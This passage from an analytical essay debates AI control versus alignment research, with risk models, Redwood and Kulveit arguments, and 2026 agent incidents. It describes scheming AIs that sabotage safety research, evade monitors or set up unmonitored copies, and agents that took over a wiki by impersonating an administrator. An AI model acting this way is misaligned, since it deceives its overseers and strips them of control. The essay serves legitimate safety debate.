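| 10% | 50% | 45% | 47.4% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 74.1% | 66.3% |

Someone can accept the commenter's risk estimates and still prefer control because of its cost. If cutting the later risk by one percentage point cost more than $18 billion, spending the billion dollars on control would be better value. One critic of Wentworth argued similarly that massive progress in alignment would be worth more than massive progress in control but seemed harder to achieve.

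The model doesn't specify how to count sabotage. If a scheming AI corrupts safety research and a superintelligence kills everyone years later, the early AI is partly to blame. Counting such cases as early failures might make the early risk 40 percent and the later risk 98.5 percent. Survival would still be 0.9 percent, but removing the early risk would now raise it to 1.5 percent. On the other hand, the model doesn't count alignment as reducing the early risk, although an aligned early AI wouldn't scheme.

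### How long control can last

Control's proponents accept that it won't work for arbitrarily powerful AI, including superintelligence. Redwood Research explains that if an untrusted model is far more capable than the people and weaker models overseeing it, they can't tell whether its work is safe. Red-team tests also become unreliable, so the developer may not learn that the safeguards are no longer adequate.

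Redwood is betting that AI will become capable of transforming safety research before it becomes too capable to control. Redwood thinks people can probably avoid building early AI that is wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results, the abilities that would do most to defeat oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI worried that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. That doesn't refute Redwood's view, because a model can be a dangerous hacker without being wildly superhuman. But if hacking ability gets far ahead of other skills, control may work for less time.

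Even during that time, the tests may be too optimistic. If the results imply that a scheming AI has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood thinks the actual chance is probably 5 to 20 percent, because the tests may have missed something. For a model with a 10 percent chance of scheming, the overall risk would then be 0.5 to 2 percent, rather than the less than 0.1 percent that the tests would suggest.

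Redwood has also estimated how long control would need to last. Suppose that developing AI that could replace all earlier human work would take 30 years of research without AI, and that a controlled AI speeds up the research thirtyfold. The research would then take one year, plus three months to set up the safeguards. An AI that sped up research 3,000-fold would finish in a few days, but setting up the safeguards would still take three months. The much more capable AI would save only about a year and might be much more dangerous.

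A year and three months may still be too long. Redwood says a company building more powerful AI as fast as possible might have an uncontrollable model less than a year after its first transformatively useful one. The company would have to slow down, and Redwood hopes the leading developers will be one to three years ahead of anyone else who could cause serious danger. Otherwise, according to EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, people who need AI's help to keep their oversight up to date could fall behind and lose the help they would need to catch up.

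*I think alignment work is more promising than control work* makes a related argument that extra control research wouldn't gain much time. Its author invents a scale of intelligence on which an AI needs 200 points to take over if nobody has worked on control. Good basic safeguards might raise this to 225. Any further safeguard has to hold against a model with at least 225 points that is trying to defeat it. Alignment researchers work on training methods and data rather than against an adversary, so the author expects their difficulties to grow more slowly.

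Several readers thought this argument left out earlier risks. An AI that can't take over the world may still be able to sabotage safety research or set up a copy of itself that nobody monitors, and control could stop it from making things easier for a stronger AI. One of these readers preferred three or four people on alignment for each one on control, which is close to the present ratio of 4.5. At eight to one, a field with 40 people on control would need 320 on alignment, and the author would rather move people to alignment from areas such as interpretability than from control.

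### Disasters that teach people something

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that successful control could also do harm by preventing the moderate disasters that would persuade people to take AI risk seriously. He calls this mostly a guess about how things will play out.

He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If it is going badly, he expects control mostly to stop AIs that the rest of society would have stopped anyway, because a single agent can't easily overthrow a modern state. Without control, the attempt would do some damage in public and people might respond, whereas a company using control would stop it in private and issue a bland statement that its safety systems had worked.

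Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the flood that comes every fifty. The dam makes people feel safe, so they build houses near the river, and the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points to aviation, where governments often acted on known problems only after people had died.

He would be right in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose control lowers the chance of an early takeover from 5 to 3 percent, but also lowers the chance of a public warning from 60 to 20 percent. A later AI brings a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, or 20 percent if people have had a warning. Without control, the later risk averages 28 percent, so humanity's chance of surviving both periods is 0.95 × 0.72, or about 68 percent. With control, the later risk averages 36 percent, so the chance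 of survival falls to 0.97 × 0.64, or about 62 percent.

The result changes if the company publishes what it catches and people take it seriously. If the chance of a warning stays at 60 percent, control raises the chance of survival to about 70 percent. Redwood counts catching an AI in the act as a success because it expects a shutdown to be much more likely once people have clear evidence of misalignment. Kulveit doubts that a company would shut down its new model just because it caught the model sabotaging something.

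One critic said they would be surprised if not looking for misalignment were the best way to get evidence of it. The critic expected a hostile AI to work quietly inside the company, out of outsiders' sight, so without control perhaps nobody would catch it. The critic also thought an AI probably wouldn't cause obvious public harm until it had a plausible chance of taking over, when a warning would come too late. Kulveit instead expected incidents to range fairly smoothly from small ones to catastrophes.

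Another critic thought it seemed "naïvely evil" to deliberately let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't asking anyone to create a disaster. The critic replied that Kulveit was still arguing against preventing one, on the basis of mistakes he expected other people to make later.

### Whether 2026 brought such a warning

Kulveit expected a range of incidents, and the summer's events support this. AI agents caused public trouble while still far from able to take over, and Kapoor and Narayanan say society reacted fiercely to these relatively small harms. A private alarm inside OpenAI would probably not have had the same effect. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* calls it lucky that the incident came to light, and suggests that OpenAI felt forced to disclose its part because Hugging Face had gone public.

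Companies have a mixed record of voluntarily disclosing such incidents. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated an administrator, in one case by using a Cyrillic letter that looks almost the same as a Latin one. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

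OpenAI has been more open at other times. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* reports that the company once paused internal use of a model so it could build new safeguards, and explained the problem publicly in detail. OpenAI also gave outside investigators access to records of the Hugging Face incident, and Platformer points out that nobody required it to publish so much detail.

The wiki incident suggests that Kulveit's argument may be better directed at secrecy than at control. Control didn't stop those agents, yet secrecy alone kept the warning from the public for months. A duty to report serious attempts, including those that safeguards catch, would address his worry without exposing people to the attempts.

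The type of safeguard also matters. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that companies moved quickly to contain AI agents after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. Blocking an attempt without recording it may remove a warning, while a monitor that records the failed attempt produces evidence, provided that somebody outside the company gets to see it.

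### The case for spending the next dollar on control

Kapoor and Narayanan would put extra money into control before alignment. In their September 2026 essay, they say it should pay for research on controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing research into tools that companies can use, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools.

They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough. They would make companies liable for what their agents do, and they see corporate governance standards as an important way to slow the most reckless development.

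Kapoor and Narayanan's case is a stronger argument for using control than for researching it. If known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, as they believe, OpenAI mainly lacked the will or organisation to apply them, and another paper might not have changed that. Research matters more for the stronger agents still to come. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is a reason to be cautious about any plan that depends on companies doing so.

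*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reaches a different conclusion from Wentworth's partly because it predicts a different future. It presents AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's view that control without alignment is enough, as well as its doubts about superintelligence, which the reply summarises as the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

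Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive would rate the later risk in the two-stage model as low. Control then looks much better, as in the bottom row of the table. Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather defend against specific dangers, including biological and military risks, and would start with hacking, where agents can already do a lot by themselves.

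The summer's incidents can't settle this disagreement. They show that companies needed better control of the agents they had in 2026, but Wentworth could accept that without changing his mind about superintelligence. His argument is about which research will matter most later, and a year of incidents with weaker models provides little evidence about that.

### Does control speed up dangerous work?

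If control lets companies get useful work out of AIs they don't trust, the companies may use that work to build superintelligence sooner. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that people would speed up the development of superintelligence at least as much as they sped up safety research. Suppose safety research needs another ten years and superintelligence needs six. If controlled AI doubles the speed of both, safety research takes five years and superintelligence takes three, so superintelligence still comes first. In this example, safety research would finish first only if AI sped it up more than about 1.67 times as much as it sped up work on superintelligence.

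Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he granted that this doesn't make the objection wrong. He still thinks improving the trade-off between safety and usefulness is a good bet. The objection also applies to alignment, because companies can use a well-behaved model to build a stronger one. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Someone persuaded by this might favour a pause over either kind of research.

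Control might help safety research more than other work if a scheming AI would otherwise sabotage safety research in particular. One commenter expected this, and another pointed out that capabilities research is harder to sabotage because its measures of progress are clearer. A sceptic doubted that a scheming AI would target only safety research. A future superintelligence might destroy earlier AIs as well as people, so a scheming AI might also want to slow the development of superintelligence unless it could ensure that the new system shared its aims.

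### What people might owe a controlled AI

The same critic who worried about speed said that building a vast system of surveillance and forced labour for misaligned AIs could be a "moral horror". This assumes that things can go well or badly for the AIs in a way that matters morally. The critic would accept some of this horror if it saved the world, but doubted that control would do so.

A defender of control sympathized with the concern about mistreating AIs but thought most of its techniques weren't wrong in themselves, unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. Reading an AI's code before running it, for example, doesn't obviously hurt the AI. The defender also thought people should try to learn what AIs want and satisfy those wishes where they can. They might, for instance, keep a model's weights so they can compensate it later.

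The harder case is an AI that doesn't want to work on any terms its developer will offer. The defender called this a bad situation and thought control wouldn't make it notably worse, but conceded that control would weaken the AI's bargaining position. That seems a real harm if the AI has interests. A worker who can't leave, refuse or hide anything depends entirely on the employer's goodwill, and a promise of later payment is worth little unless somebody can enforce it.

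Treating AIs as enemies may also be unwise even if they have no such interests. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* raises the possibility that control would create a more adversarial relationship with AIs and make misalignment more likely. A reader suggested that this might happen through training data, if later models read about developers treating today's models as untrusted adversaries and learn to act as adversaries themselves. Another reader doubted that a useful model would be so easily influenced, and proposed that developers deal honestly with their models and make clear how likely they think it is that a given model is misaligned.
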